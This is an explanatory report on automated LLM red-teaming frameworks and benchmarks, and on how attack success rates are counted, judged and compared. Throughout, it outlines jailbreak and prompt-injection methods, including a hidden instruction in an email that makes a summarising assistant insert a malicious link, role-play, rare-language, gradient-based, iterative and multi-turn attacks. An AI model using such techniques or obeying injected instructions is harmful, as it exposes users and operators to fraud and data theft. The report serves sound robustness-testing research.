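# Measuring how useful LLM attack and red-teaming frameworks are for robustness testing

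## What attack frameworks do and what their scores are used for

An attack framework is software that automatically attacks a large language model (LLM), or an application built on one, to make it break its rules, and then reports how often the attacks worked. It automates red teaming. That term comes from military exercises and computer security, where it means attacking your own side's system before an enemy does. Companies at first red-teamed language models mostly by hand. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, report that their team at Microsoft built its own framework because the growing number and variety of the company's products made fully manual testing impractical.

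Most of the attacks are jailbreaks or prompt injections. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as help with building weapons, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. A prompt injection disguises the attacker's instructions as harmless input. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes an indirect form, in which the instructions sit in a document, web page or database that the application reads later. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user an email with a hidden instruction, and the summary then contains a malicious link. The attack works because LLMs often fail to separate the instructions they should follow from the data they should only process.

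Testers can usually recognize a successful jailbreak from the text of the reply, but they may be able to detect a successful injection only from what the application does next. Strands Agents, a software kit for building AI agents, advises its users to attack the agent with its tools and filters attached, because risks such as data theft appear only when the tools are present.

### One attack, from goal to score

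Suppose the attack goal is to get a customer-service chatbot to write a fraudulent email. The framework first applies a technique that turns the plain request into something the chatbot is less likely to refuse, such as a role-play or a translation into a rare language. It sends the result to the target chatbot and collects the response. A judge then marks the response as a success or a failure. The judge can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, another LLM or a person. After many such rounds, the framework reports the percentage of responses marked as successes.

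Some frameworks use the results of earlier attacks to shape later ones. Promptfoo's *Architecture* describes a cycle in which each failed attempt becomes context for the next, until an attack succeeds or the attempts reach a set limit.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) writes the same sequence in symbols. A base prompt $P$ states the harmful request, and a transformation $\tau$ maps it to the attack prompt $\tau(P)$. The target $L$ returns a response $R = L(\tau(P); \phi)$, where $\phi$ is the target's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), sampling randomness and maximum output length. The judge $J$ maps the response and the base prompt to 0 or 1. The notation includes $\phi$ because some attacks change these settings instead of the prompt.

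The main frameworks share this sequence but name its parts differently. The table takes its terms from NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*, from Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, from Promptfoo, and from Confident AI's *The LLM Red Teaming Framework*, which describes the tool DeepTeam.

| Stage | garak | PyRIT | promptfoo | DeepTeam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack goal | probe | dataset prompt | plugin | vulnerability |
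| Technique | probe, buff | attack, converter | strategy | attack |
| Link to the target | generator | target | target | model callback |
| Judge | detector | scorer | detector, LLM grader | metric |

(A "generator" in garak connects to the model under attack. It does not generate the attacks.)

The printed rate is usually some version of the attack success rate, or ASR. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a harmful behaviour $y$, an attack method $g$ and a target $f$ as

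$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_N$ are the attack prompts that $g$ produced, $f_T(x_i)$ is the target's reply of $T$ tokens (word fragments), and $c$ is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise.

The definition leaves much open to interpretation. For example, a tester might use one attack prompt for each of four attack goals and sample five responses to each prompt.

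| Attack goal | Successes in five responses |
|---|---|
| A | 0 |
| B | 0 |
| C | 1 |
| D | 5 |

Six of the 20 responses are successes, so the ASR over attempts is 30%. The attack succeeded at least once on two of the four goals, so the ASR over goals is 50%. NVIDIA's garak, which samples five responses per prompt by default, would report 14/20 because it counts the responses where the attack failed. DeepTeam also reports a passing rate, so a higher number is better in these two tools but worse in most research papers. If the judge was wrong about the one success on goal C, correcting the error lowers the ASR over attempts from 30% to 25% and the ASR over goals from 50% to 25%.

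### How techniques differ

A single-turn attack puts everything into one message. A multi-turn attack is a conversation in which early messages set up later ones. Crescendo, the best-known multi-turn attack, starts with harmless questions and escalates gradually. Purpura and colleagues distinguish both types from iterative attacks, which rewrite a single message after each failure. In PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement) and TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning), which are both iterative, an attacker model writes a prompt, an evaluator model scores the reply, and the score goes back to the attacker model. An iterative attack may take dozens of attempts, but the target never receives a long conversation. A test made up only of iterative attacks can therefore miss weaknesses that appear when an application keeps its conversation history.

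Techniques also differ in the access they need. White-box (or open-box) attacks use the model's internals, above all its weights. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), for instance, uses the weights to compute which tokens will make a harmful reply more probable. It is slow, and Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on one A100 processor to generate a single attack prompt against a 7-billion-parameter model. Black-box (closed-box) attacks only require sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all that most commercial systems allow. White-box attacks can still matter for those systems, since some prompts optimised on an open model also work on a closed one. But Bullwinkel and colleagues found in their own operations that simple hand-made techniques often worked as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better.

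The last distinction causes the most confusion, because people use "adaptive" in two senses. A static attack is fixed in advance, whatever the target does. Tool makers tend to call any attack adaptive if it reacts to the target's replies, as PAIR and Crescendo do. Researchers who study defences use the word more strictly, for an attack designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Crescendo run with its default settings against a new filter is adaptive only in the loose sense. This report uses the strict sense from here on, because defences that stop static attacks often fail against attacks tailored to them.

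### Three kinds of tool

Garak is the standard example of a scanner, a tool that runs ready-made probes. NVIDIA maintains it under the Apache 2.0 licence and compares it to nmap, a program that scans computer networks for openings. Version 0.18.0 has more than 190 probes for problems including jailbreaks, prompt injection, data leakage, misinformation and invented software packages. Each probe comes with recommended detectors, and a scan runs every active probe by default.

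In a second kind of tool, an attacker LLM writes or refines the attacks. PyRIT, from Microsoft's AI Red Team, is at version 1.2.1. Microsoft's *PyRIT* page describes a package with a command-line scanner, a graphical interface and a Python library. The attacker LLM must not refuse to produce attacks, and Bullwinkel and colleagues mention using uncensored versions of models like GPT-4. DeepTeam, from the company Confident AI, needs no prepared dataset. It generates attacks for more than 50 kinds of vulnerability, delivers them by more than 20 methods, and uses an LLM to judge each result as pass or fail.

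Promptfoo also belongs to this group. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report more than 350,000 developer users in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*. On 9 March 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported its acquisition by OpenAI. Promptfoo's project page now describes it as part of OpenAI and still open source under the MIT licence. Microsoft, NVIDIA and OpenAI, which own the three best-known frameworks, also release models that these frameworks could be used to test. Open code lets outsiders check how such a tool scores its owner's models.

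Scanners and attacker-model tools now overlap. Garak includes probes based on TAP and other attacker-model methods, and Microsoft's *PyRIT Scanner* page lists a packaged test in the style of garak. A comparison of garak with PyRIT therefore means little unless readers know which components ran. Newer tools also automate the choice of attack. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) describes an agent that takes a goal in ordinary language and picks from more than 45 attacks. All three work for Dreadnode, the company that developed the agent. They report a success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. This rate depends on the selection of attacks as well as on the attacks themselves.

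Benchmark suites, the third kind, compare attacks and models under fixed conditions. HarmBench set the pattern in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which method performed best. One overlooked setting, the number of tokens the target may generate before the judge evaluates its reply, changed the ASR by up to 30%. HarmBench fixed that number at 512. It also fixed the judge and the list of 510 harmful behaviours (400 for text, 110 involving images), and it prohibits tuning an attack or defence on the 410 behaviours reserved for testing.

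HarmBench counts a response as a success if the model clearly attempts the forbidden task, even if the result is faulty, so that a model does not look safe merely because it is incompetent. The designers also wanted requests for which an LLM gives more help than a search engine. To check this, one of them spent ten minutes searching Google for 20 randomly sampled requests from each of three sets. This person found answers for 55% and 50% of the requests from two older datasets, and for none of the HarmBench requests that come with a specific context.

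The first run tested 18 attack methods against 33 models. Those models and their rates are long out of date, but the approach is still used. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also compares results under attack with a baseline, and ties the baseline to a safety standard that several organisations developed together. It treats the publication of prompts and evaluators by the most widely used jailbreak benchmarks as a gap. Publishing them makes results easy to reproduce, but it also lets developers train against the test.

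### Four uses of a score

How useful a framework is depends on how people use its results. The four common uses each require a different property. A tool can be excellent for one use and poor for another, so no single number can express its value.

The oldest use of attack frameworks is to show that a flaw exists. One verified success is enough, and the success rate hardly matters. A framework that finds one new and serious flaw in a thousand attempts is useful even though its ASR over attempts is 0.1%. But it needs to cover many kinds of attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a model that usually refused illegal requests in text but often complied when the instructions appeared inside an image. A framework that sends only text would have missed this, whatever its success rate. In another of their operations, the team chained several weaknesses together, using manually written prompt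 injections, and extracted private user data. They insist that this work is not benchmarking, because a benchmark measures predefined kinds of harm. Judge errors do little damage here, since a person can read the transcript that shows the flaw.

Developers also use attack frameworks to check whether old holes have reopened after they change the system prompt or swap the model. Repeatability matters more than ingenuity here, which gives the plain scanner an advantage. An attacker model may write new prompts on every run, so the score can change even when the target has not. Developers usually address this by saving the attacks that worked and replaying them, as Strands Agents recommends. Freenor and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, repeat every attack word for word several times and compute a success rate for each one. The worked example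 shows why this helps. If goal D drops from five successes in five to none, something has changed. The same may not be true of a drop from one in five to none for goal C, because an attack with a true success rate of one in five fails five times in a row in about a third of cases ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$).

Ranking models, defences or attack methods requires comparable test conditions above all. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak that scores 0.65 and an older one that scores 0.40 on the same system. Calling the new method better is a claim about attacks and requests beyond that test, and the scores can't support it if they measure different things. It would be like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. They find that mismatches of this kind are common in published attack comparisons. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable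 Across Jailbreak Papers* describes a simple first check, which is to run the requests with no attack technique. If many already count as successes, the score mostly reflects the choice of requests or the judge's rules. Even a well-controlled ranking depends on which attacks and models are included. In the HarmBench comparison, every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model did badly against at least one attack.

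The most demanding use is to support a claim that a system is robust. The evidence is a low attack success rate, which can result from either a strong target or a weak attack. The framework therefore has to be strong and varied enough for its failure to indicate a strong target. Even then, the claim should be limited to a stated level of attack effort. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They see the realistic aim as making attacks cost more than they are worth.

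HarmBench shows how a narrow test can mislead. Mazeika and colleagues trained Zephyr 7B to refuse attack prompts that GCG kept updating during the training. Afterwards, GCG succeeded with 5.9% of its prompts against this model, compared with 31.8% and 30.2% against two versions of Meta's Llama 2. The training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP, and averaged over all attacks, both Llama 2 models were more robust than the retrained Zephyr.

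## Counting attempts and what a success rate estimates

In the four-goal example above, the same 20 responses gave an ASR of 30% or 50%, depending on how the tester counted. Chouldechova and colleagues treat any such rate as an estimate, like an opinion poll result, and start by asking what quantity it estimates.

### The quantity behind the rate

Chouldechova and colleagues define that quantity with a probabilistic threat model, $\mathcal{M}=(s,\mathcal{D},\mathcal{C})$. The success criterion $s$ determines which responses truly count as violations. The goal distribution $\mathcal{D}$ describes the harmful requests and how often each occurs. The conditions $\mathcal{C}$ cover what the attacker knows, what they can change and what resources they have. For the customer-service chatbot, $s$ might require an email that a fraudster could send without editing. $\mathcal{D}$ might be the requests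 that fraudsters make, and $\mathcal{C}$ might allow 20 messages and no access to the model's weights.

Testers use a judge that approximates $s$ and a list of requests that is at best a sample from $\mathcal{D}$. The ASR they compute estimates the attack success probability, $\alpha$, which is the rate they would find with a perfect judge and an endless supply of requests from $\mathcal{D}$.

A comparison of two attack success rates (ASRs) is sound if it has conceptual coherence, meaning the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity, meaning each ASR accurately measures its own probability. Judging errors reduce validity, and so do test requests that aren't harmful. Collecting more responses fixes neither problem, because it only narrows the confidence interval around what may be the wrong quantity.

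Running the same test on two systems does not guarantee comparable results. If one model's developers trained on the benchmark's prompts, the test measures something different for each model. Different tests can still give comparable results. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of measuring toxic speech in Canada, which needs one definition but separate procedures for English and French. A precisely measured rate can also be irrelevant to safety, as it would be if a tester counted every response containing the word "hibiscus" as a violation.

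### At least one success in K attempts

The most common failure of coherence concerns the number of attempts. Suppose an attack succeeds on some goal with probability $p$ each time. One attempt fails with probability $1-p$, and $K$ independent attempts all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$P(\text{any of } K) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

This grows quickly even when $p$ is small.

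| Success probability per attempt | K = 1 | K = 10 | K = 50 | K = 392 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% | 32.4% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 98.0% |
| 10% | 10.0% | 65.1% | 99.5% | 100.0% |

An attack that works once in a hundred tries can have a reported success rate of 1% or 98%, depending on the number of attempts allowed. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that $p$ stays the same. Attempts in PAIR and other iterative attacks are not independent, since each new prompt depends on earlier failures, but the success rates of these attacks also rise with the number of attempts.

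Huang and colleagues developed Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies the target's sampling settings, such as temperature, which controls how random the reply is. They tested it against GCG on Llama 2 13B Chat and reported success rates of 0.89 for their own method and 0.31 for GCG. Chouldechova and colleagues traced how each rate was produced. For Generation Exploitation, the testers sampled eight responses under each of 49 settings, or 392 per goal. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the judge evaluated that one. For GCG, the testers ran 500 optimisation steps and then sampled a single response to the final prompt.

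The 0.89 is therefore close to the rate at which at least one of 392 attempts succeeds, while the 0.31 is the success rate of a single attempt. GCG's optimisation steps used computing time but gave it no extra chances to succeed. A fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, for example by trying 392 of the 500 prompts it produced during optimisation.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with 49 samples per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the one-shot rate stayed at about 0.2 for all but the highest temperatures, which is lower than GCG's 0.31. The two figures come from separate experiments, so they don't establish that GCG is the stronger attack, but they don't support the claim that it is weaker either. The any-of-49 rate rose with temperature. At a low temperature, the model gives nearly the same reply every time, so each request almost always succeeds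 or almost always fails, and asking again changes little. At a higher temperature, many requests that failed every time at a low temperature sometimes succeed, while others succeed less often, so the average hardly changes. On the 7B model, the one-shot rate rose more clearly with temperature.

Giving two attacks the same number of attempts can reverse their ranking. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared two techniques on the open model Vicuna-7B with 50 goals. DeepInception wraps the request in a fixed fictional scenario, while the other technique, rewriting, has the target model rephrase the request repeatedly. With one response per goal for DeepInception and up to 25 for rewriting, rewriting led by 64% to 32%. With at most five responses per goal for each, DeepInception led by 66% to 16%. The second test also cut rewriting from five separate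 searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. Each set-up ran only once.

### Asking again without a jailbreak

If repetition alone raises the success rate this much, an attack needs to succeed more often than repeating the plain request does. Chouldechova and colleagues tested this with 160 requests from an evaluation by Chu and colleagues, who had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models. Chu and colleagues gave each jailbreak about 50 attempts per goal but sent each plain request only once. On Llama 2 7B Chat, one of the safest models in that evaluation, the plain requests had a success rate of 0.31.

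Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same plain requests 50 times, without a jailbreak, at a temperature of 2.0. For 83% of the requests, at least one response succeeded. The best of the 17 methods had scored 0.88 on this model, and most of the others below 0.6.

This result calls for caution because the judge was not the one Chu and colleagues used, so the 0.83 and the 0.88 are not strictly comparable. A temperature of 2.0 is also high, and many of the requests were so mild that answering them would break no reasonable rule.

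The experiment by Nguyen and colleagues avoids two of these problems. They used 50 plainly harmful requests and a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a popular program for running open models. When they sent each request to Llama 2 7B once, none of their three automated judges found a success. They then sent each request 100 times. The judge with the lowest count, an LLM that scores how specific and convincing an answer is, found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The other two judges gave 80% and 100%. One of the researchers also read the responses and, without formal criteria, estimated about 42%.

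A model that refused every request on the first try gave a harmful answer to roughly half of them within 100 tries. Some of that increase may come from judging errors. If a judge wrongly passes 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses per goal will produce at least one false success on 39.5% of goals. Nguyen and colleagues don't settle how much of the increase is real, but their manual review suggests that most of it is.

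The baseline for a framework needs as many attempts as the attack. If a technique gets five responses per goal, the tester should also send the unchanged request five times under the same settings, because only the difference between the two success rates is due to the technique. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a tougher baseline, Best-of-N, which makes small random changes to the request's text before each attempt.

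### Two attacks under three rules

The opposite of any-of-K is to count a goal only if every attempt succeeds. With $p$ as the success probability on a randomly drawn goal, and $\mathbb{E}$ as the average over goals, the three rules are

$$\text{one-shot}=\mathbb{E}[p],\qquad \text{any-of-}K=\mathbb{E}\big[1-(1-p)^K\big],\qquad \text{all-of-}k=\mathbb{E}\big[p^k\big]$$

An invented example shows how far they can differ. Attack A succeeds with probability 0.2 on every goal. Attack B succeeds with probability 0.6 on 30% of goals and never on the rest.

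| Rule | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.20 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 |
| Any-of-10 | 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89 | 0.3 × (1 − 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.30 |
| All-of-3 | 0.2³ = 0.008 | 0.3 × 0.6³ ≈ 0.065 |

The two attacks have almost the same success rate on a single attempt. With ten attempts, A reaches nearly three times as many goals as B. If three successes in a row are required, B reaches eight times as many goals as A.

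The shapes of the two curves explain this. The curve $1-(1-p)^K$ rises steeply when $p$ is near zero and then flattens, so a small chance on many goals helps the any-of-K rate. A large chance on a few goals helps the all-of-k rate, because $p^k$ stays close to zero until $p$ is large. Of all attacks with the same one-shot rate, the one with an equal chance on every goal has the highest any-of-K rate and the lowest all-of-k rate.

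Which attack is more useful depends on the purpose. A is better for an attacker who can retry a chatbot freely. It is also better for a tester who wants to support a claim of robustness, because B would leave 70% of the goals looking safe no matter how long it ran. B is better for a developer who replays old attacks after every update, because its successes recur more often. The one-shot rate matters most when the attacker has only one chance, as with an email that the assistant will read once.

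The example also shows why the average alone is not enough to convert one rate into another. Promptfoo gives a formula for estimating the success probability per attempt from an any-of-K rate, $p \approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR})^{1/K}$, and notes that it assumes identical, independent attempts. For attack B, the any-of-10 rate of 0.30 would give about 0.035, but the true one-shot rate is 0.18, about five times as high. Converting the one-shot rate of 0.18 to an any-of-10 rate under the same assumption would give 0.86, but B reaches only 0.30.

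A tester needs the number of attempts and successes for each goal. With $c$ successes in $n$ attempts at a goal, the estimate is $1-\binom{n-c}{K}/\binom{n}{K}$ for any-of-K and $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$ for all-of-k, as long as $K$ and $k$ are no larger than $n$. Goal C in the earlier example had one success in five attempts, which gives 0.4 for any-of-2 and 0 for all-of-2. A framework that stops at the first success saves money, but a tester can't tell from its logs whether the attack would have worked again.

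Rankings also change in practice as attempts increase. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) attacked GPT-4.1-mini with 159 HarmBench requests. They compared ADV-LLM, which uses a model trained to write adversarial endings for prompts, with an attack that changes letters and capitalisation at random. ADV-LLM was ahead on the first attempt, but the random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts per request, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of the requests and ADV-LLM on 75.2%, according to the HarmBench classifier.

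Running 1,000 attempts on every goal is expensive, so Feng and colleagues looked for a way to predict the result from 100. The obvious method is to put each goal's observed success rate into the any-of-K formula. That comes out too low. A goal with a true success probability of 0.2% has an 82% chance of showing no successes in 100 attempts, and the formula then treats it as impossible, although it has an 86% chance of falling within 1,000. Their method, SABER, instead assumes that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. It fits the curve to the results for all goals together and extends the measured rate:

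$$1-\mathrm{ASR}_N \approx \left(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

Here $n$ is the number of attempts made, and $N$ is the larger number of attempts we want to predict the rate for. The parameter $a$ is smaller when more goals have success probabilities close to zero, and the rate then climbs more slowly. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and judge, the predictions for 1,000 attempts missed by 1.7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the obvious method.

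A Beta distribution assumes that an attack has some chance of reaching every goal, so the formula predicts that every attack's success rate will approach 100% as attempts increase. This would be badly wrong for an attack like B. The close fit at 1,000 attempts shows that the assumption worked for these attacks and targets up to that point, but a tester with a different attack would have to check it again.

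### Success on every attempt

All-of-k has had much less attention than any-of-K. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), who work at Qualcomm, propose it as a metric under the name Consistency for Attack Success (CAS). If $r_j$ is 1 when the $j$-th verdict is "harmful" and 0 otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{CAS}(r,k)=\prod_{j=1}^{k} r_j$$

A single "safe" verdict makes the product zero. The success rate is the share of prompts with a CAS of 1. When $k=1$, this is the ordinary one-shot rate.

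The metric is applied at two points. In CAS-eval, the judge assesses $k$ times whether the response to a finished jailbreak is harmful. In CAS-gen, the target receives the attack prompt $k$ times during the search for jailbreaks, and only prompts that succeed every time are kept. The experiments covered four attacks (Best-of-N, PAIR, TAP and Crescendo) and five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, served as judges.

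When Monteuuis and colleagues raised $k$ from 1 to 10 in CAS-eval, the success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all 11 combinations they tested. PAIR's rate, for instance, dropped from 96% to 80%. They then set the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always gave the same verdict on the same response, and the fall disappeared. Crescendo's rate for $k=10$ was 32% with the judge's temperature at 1.0 and 86% with it at zero.

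The judge's randomness therefore caused the whole decline. This shows that judge settings matter, and few papers report them, but it is not evidence that the attacks are unreliable. If the target had produced a new response for each verdict, its own randomness would have lowered the rate even with a deterministic judge.

Monteuuis and colleagues describe the rate at $k=1$ as inflated and the stricter one as a correction. The stricter rule does correct for borderline responses that pass by luck, but it also discards real successes. A judge that recognises a harmful response 95% of the time will do so ten times in a row in only 60% of cases. If the aim is just to remove the judge's randomness, setting its temperature to zero is simpler and doesn't systematically raise or lower the rate.

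PAIR stayed ahead of TAP, and TAP ahead of Best-of-N, at every $k$. This doesn't conflict with the invented example, in which all-of-3 reversed the order of A and B, because that example ran the attack three times. In this case the attack ran once and only the judging was repeated, and a noisy judge may well lower all the rates by similar amounts.

When discussing random variation between runs, the paper also describes a set of only ten prompts, where one changed verdict shifts the rate by ten points, but its formula for confidence intervals assumes 1,000 prompts with five runs each. For a success rate of 80%, those 5,000 runs would give a 95% interval of about 79% to 81%. Ten prompts with five runs each would give about 67% to 89%, and even that is too narrow, because runs on the same prompt are not independent. If the paper used only ten prompts, the three attacks could easily rank differently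 on another set.

CAS-gen comes closer to testing whether an attack works repeatedly. Keeping only prompts that had succeeded ten times in a row, instead of once, raised the later success rate (at $k=10$ in CAS-eval) by 12 to 30 points. This takes more queries, because the search has to continue until it finds such a prompt.

*Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* measures repeatability directly. It generated 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against a simulated application built on GPT-4o. Most attacks had success rates near zero, while a smaller group succeeded much more often. The average over all attacks is the one-shot success rate, so reporting only this average would have hidden the more reliable group. GPT-4o also judged the results, at a temperature of 1, so some of the variation between repeats may come from the judge.

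### Repeats, settings and targets

People call an attack consistent if it works again when repeated word for word, works under many settings, or works against many models. All-of-$k$ measures the first of these when the attack itself is run $k$ times. The three are unrelated, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) examined how an attack's success rate varies with its settings. The paper ran PAIR on 100 HarmBench goals with each of the three instruction templates that PAIR's developers had released for the attacker model. Against Mistral-7B, the best template reached 69% of goals, and the three together reached 88%. The paper also tested bijection learning, which teaches the target a made-up code and then sends the request in that code. On the same model, the best of 36 versions reached 81%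 of goals and the average version reached 16%. Together, the 36 versions reached all 100 goals.

They conclude that different versions reach different goals, and that researchers should report the average and the combined coverage alongside the best result. The advice is sensible, but the combined figures count a goal as reached if any of 3 or any of 36 attempts succeeded, while the best template or version had only one attempt per goal. Repeating the best one 3 or 36 times would also have reached more goals. Without those repeated runs for comparison, it isn't clear how much of the extra coverage comes from variety and how much from additional attempts.

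The same data give different "Top-1" success rates depending on how the term is defined. Chouldechova and colleagues found that Chu and colleagues use it for the share of goals that at least one variant reaches, while the paper that introduced the attack GPTFuzzer uses it for the success rate of the single best variant. For PAIR on Mistral-7B, the first definition gives 88% and the second gives 69%. The second figure also depends on how the testers chose the best variant. If 20 variants all have a true success rate of 50% and each is tested on 50 goals, the highest score will average about 63% by chance. Testing the chosen variant on new goals removes this bias.

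Repeating an attack on one model, even if it succeeds every time, does not show how well it will work on another. When Maple and colleagues ran the same 36 versions of bijection learning against two models, the best of them reached 81% of goals on Mistral-7B but only 17% on Llama-3.1-8B.

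## The judge that decides whether an attack succeeded

Every rate in the previous section is calculated from a judge's verdicts, which can be wrong. Setting the judge's temperature to zero removes random variation between repeats, but a judge that misclassifies a response will then make the same mistake every time. Such errors can make a weak attack look strong, or make one of two equally safe systems look worse than the other.

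### Four kinds of judge

Refusal matching is the simplest method and takes the least compute. The software searches the response for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *Scoring Scorers* (Song, 2026) describes PyRIT's early judges as simple string matching of this sort. Refusal matching can count gibberish, jokes and answers to a different question as successes. It can also miss real successes. The list of 37 phrases tested in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) includes "never" and "is not", so a detailed harmful answer containing either counts as a refusal.

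Developers train safety classifiers on labelled examples, and those examples determine what the classifiers flag as harmful. The HarmBench classifier checks whether the response is a clear instance of the requested behaviour. Meta's Llama Guard 3 checks whether the text is unsafe. OpenAI's Moderation service scores the response without the request as context and has no category for misinformation.

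An LLM judge is a general-purpose model given instructions that define harm and tell it how to judge. Some instructions are a single line asking for a harm rating from 1 to 5, while others set out many rules. Song's team at Microsoft noticed that such judges sometimes flagged off-topic replies or harmless text that sounded dangerous. The judges also missed harmful content behind disclaimers and polite wording.

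Human labels usually serve as the reference for the other three, but people need a criterion too. The annotator for Wan and colleagues accepted any real steps towards hacking or weapons as a success, even if the steps would not work. For fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes and clearly labelled fiction did not count. The labelling scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is broader. It counts a response as harmful if the model largely complies but presents the request as fictional. Two careful people could therefore label the same fake news story differently. (Whether a harmful answer would actually help anyone is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

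One response in Wan and colleagues' experiments shows how the definitions differ. Meta's Llama 3 answered a request for fake news with an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI Moderation flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and one of the LLM judges treated it as parody.

Red-teaming papers often don't specify which definition of harm they use. Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 such papers from major conferences and found that five developed their own definition, 23 adopted one from earlier work, 18 left it to the judge model and 23 gave none. The papers judged attacks with safety classifiers (39 papers), LLM judges (35), refusal matching (14) and human labels (13), often in combination. The search covered papers that describe their work as red teaming, so it may have missed industry reports and jailbreak studies that use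 other terms.

### How errors shift the rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real failures that it counts as successes. Let $a$ be the true success rate when the target gives one response per goal. Real successes then contribute $\mathrm{TPR}\times a$ to the reported rate and real failures contribute $\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$, so the expected result is

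$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}]=\mathrm{TPR}\times a+\mathrm{FPR}\times(1-a)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how a judge can make two systems' attack success rates appear different when they are the same. In their example, attacks actually succeed half the time on each system, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
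| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge's accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected ASR | 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46 | 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 |

System B looks 14 points more vulnerable only because the judge more readily counts its responses as successful attacks. Checking the judge's accuracy on each system would not reveal this, because accuracy combines false positives and false negatives into one number.

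If the tester knows both error rates, solving the formula for $a$ removes the bias:

$$\hat a=\frac{\mathrm{ASR}-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

For system A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5, and for system B it gives (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges and shows that the direction of the bias depends on the true rate. A judge with the error rates for system B overestimates the success rate when the true rate is below 75% and underestimates it when the true rate is above 75%.

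Judges from the same framework can report very different success rates for the same responses. Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares PyRIT's judges with human labels. One uses GPT-4o to detect refusals and counts every other response as a success. It catches 96% of the real successes, but only 76% of the responses it counts as successes are real ones (its precision). Another GPT-4o judge checks directly whether the response achieved the attack goal. It catches only 70% of the real successes, with a precision of 89%. The two have similar accuracy, at 83% and 81%. These figures imply that about 48% of the labelled responses were real successes. The refusal judge would report a success rate of 61%, and the direct judge 38%.

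A judge's errors can also change the attack itself. In PyRIT's multi-turn attacks, a verdict of success ends the conversation, so a false positive stops an attack that might have gone on to succeed.

### Why hardened targets are harder to score

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05 would be good by the standards above. The table shows how many successes it would count in 1,000 responses from a weak target and 1,000 from a hardened one.

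| | Weak target, a = 0.50 | Hardened target, a = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Real successes counted | 450 | 18 |
| Failures counted as successes | 25 | 49 |
| Reported ASR | 47.5% | 6.7% |
| False share of counted successes | 5% | 73% |

On the hardened target, the reported success rate is more than three times the true one, and about 73% of the counted successes are false. The judge still counts 5% of failed attacks as successes, but there are now 980 failed attacks instead of 500.

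False positives also hide differences between frameworks. If a second framework truly succeeded on 4% of responses from the hardened target, twice the first framework's rate, the judge would report 8.4% for the second and 6.7% for the first. Most of each figure would be false positives, and any-of-K counting would add more.

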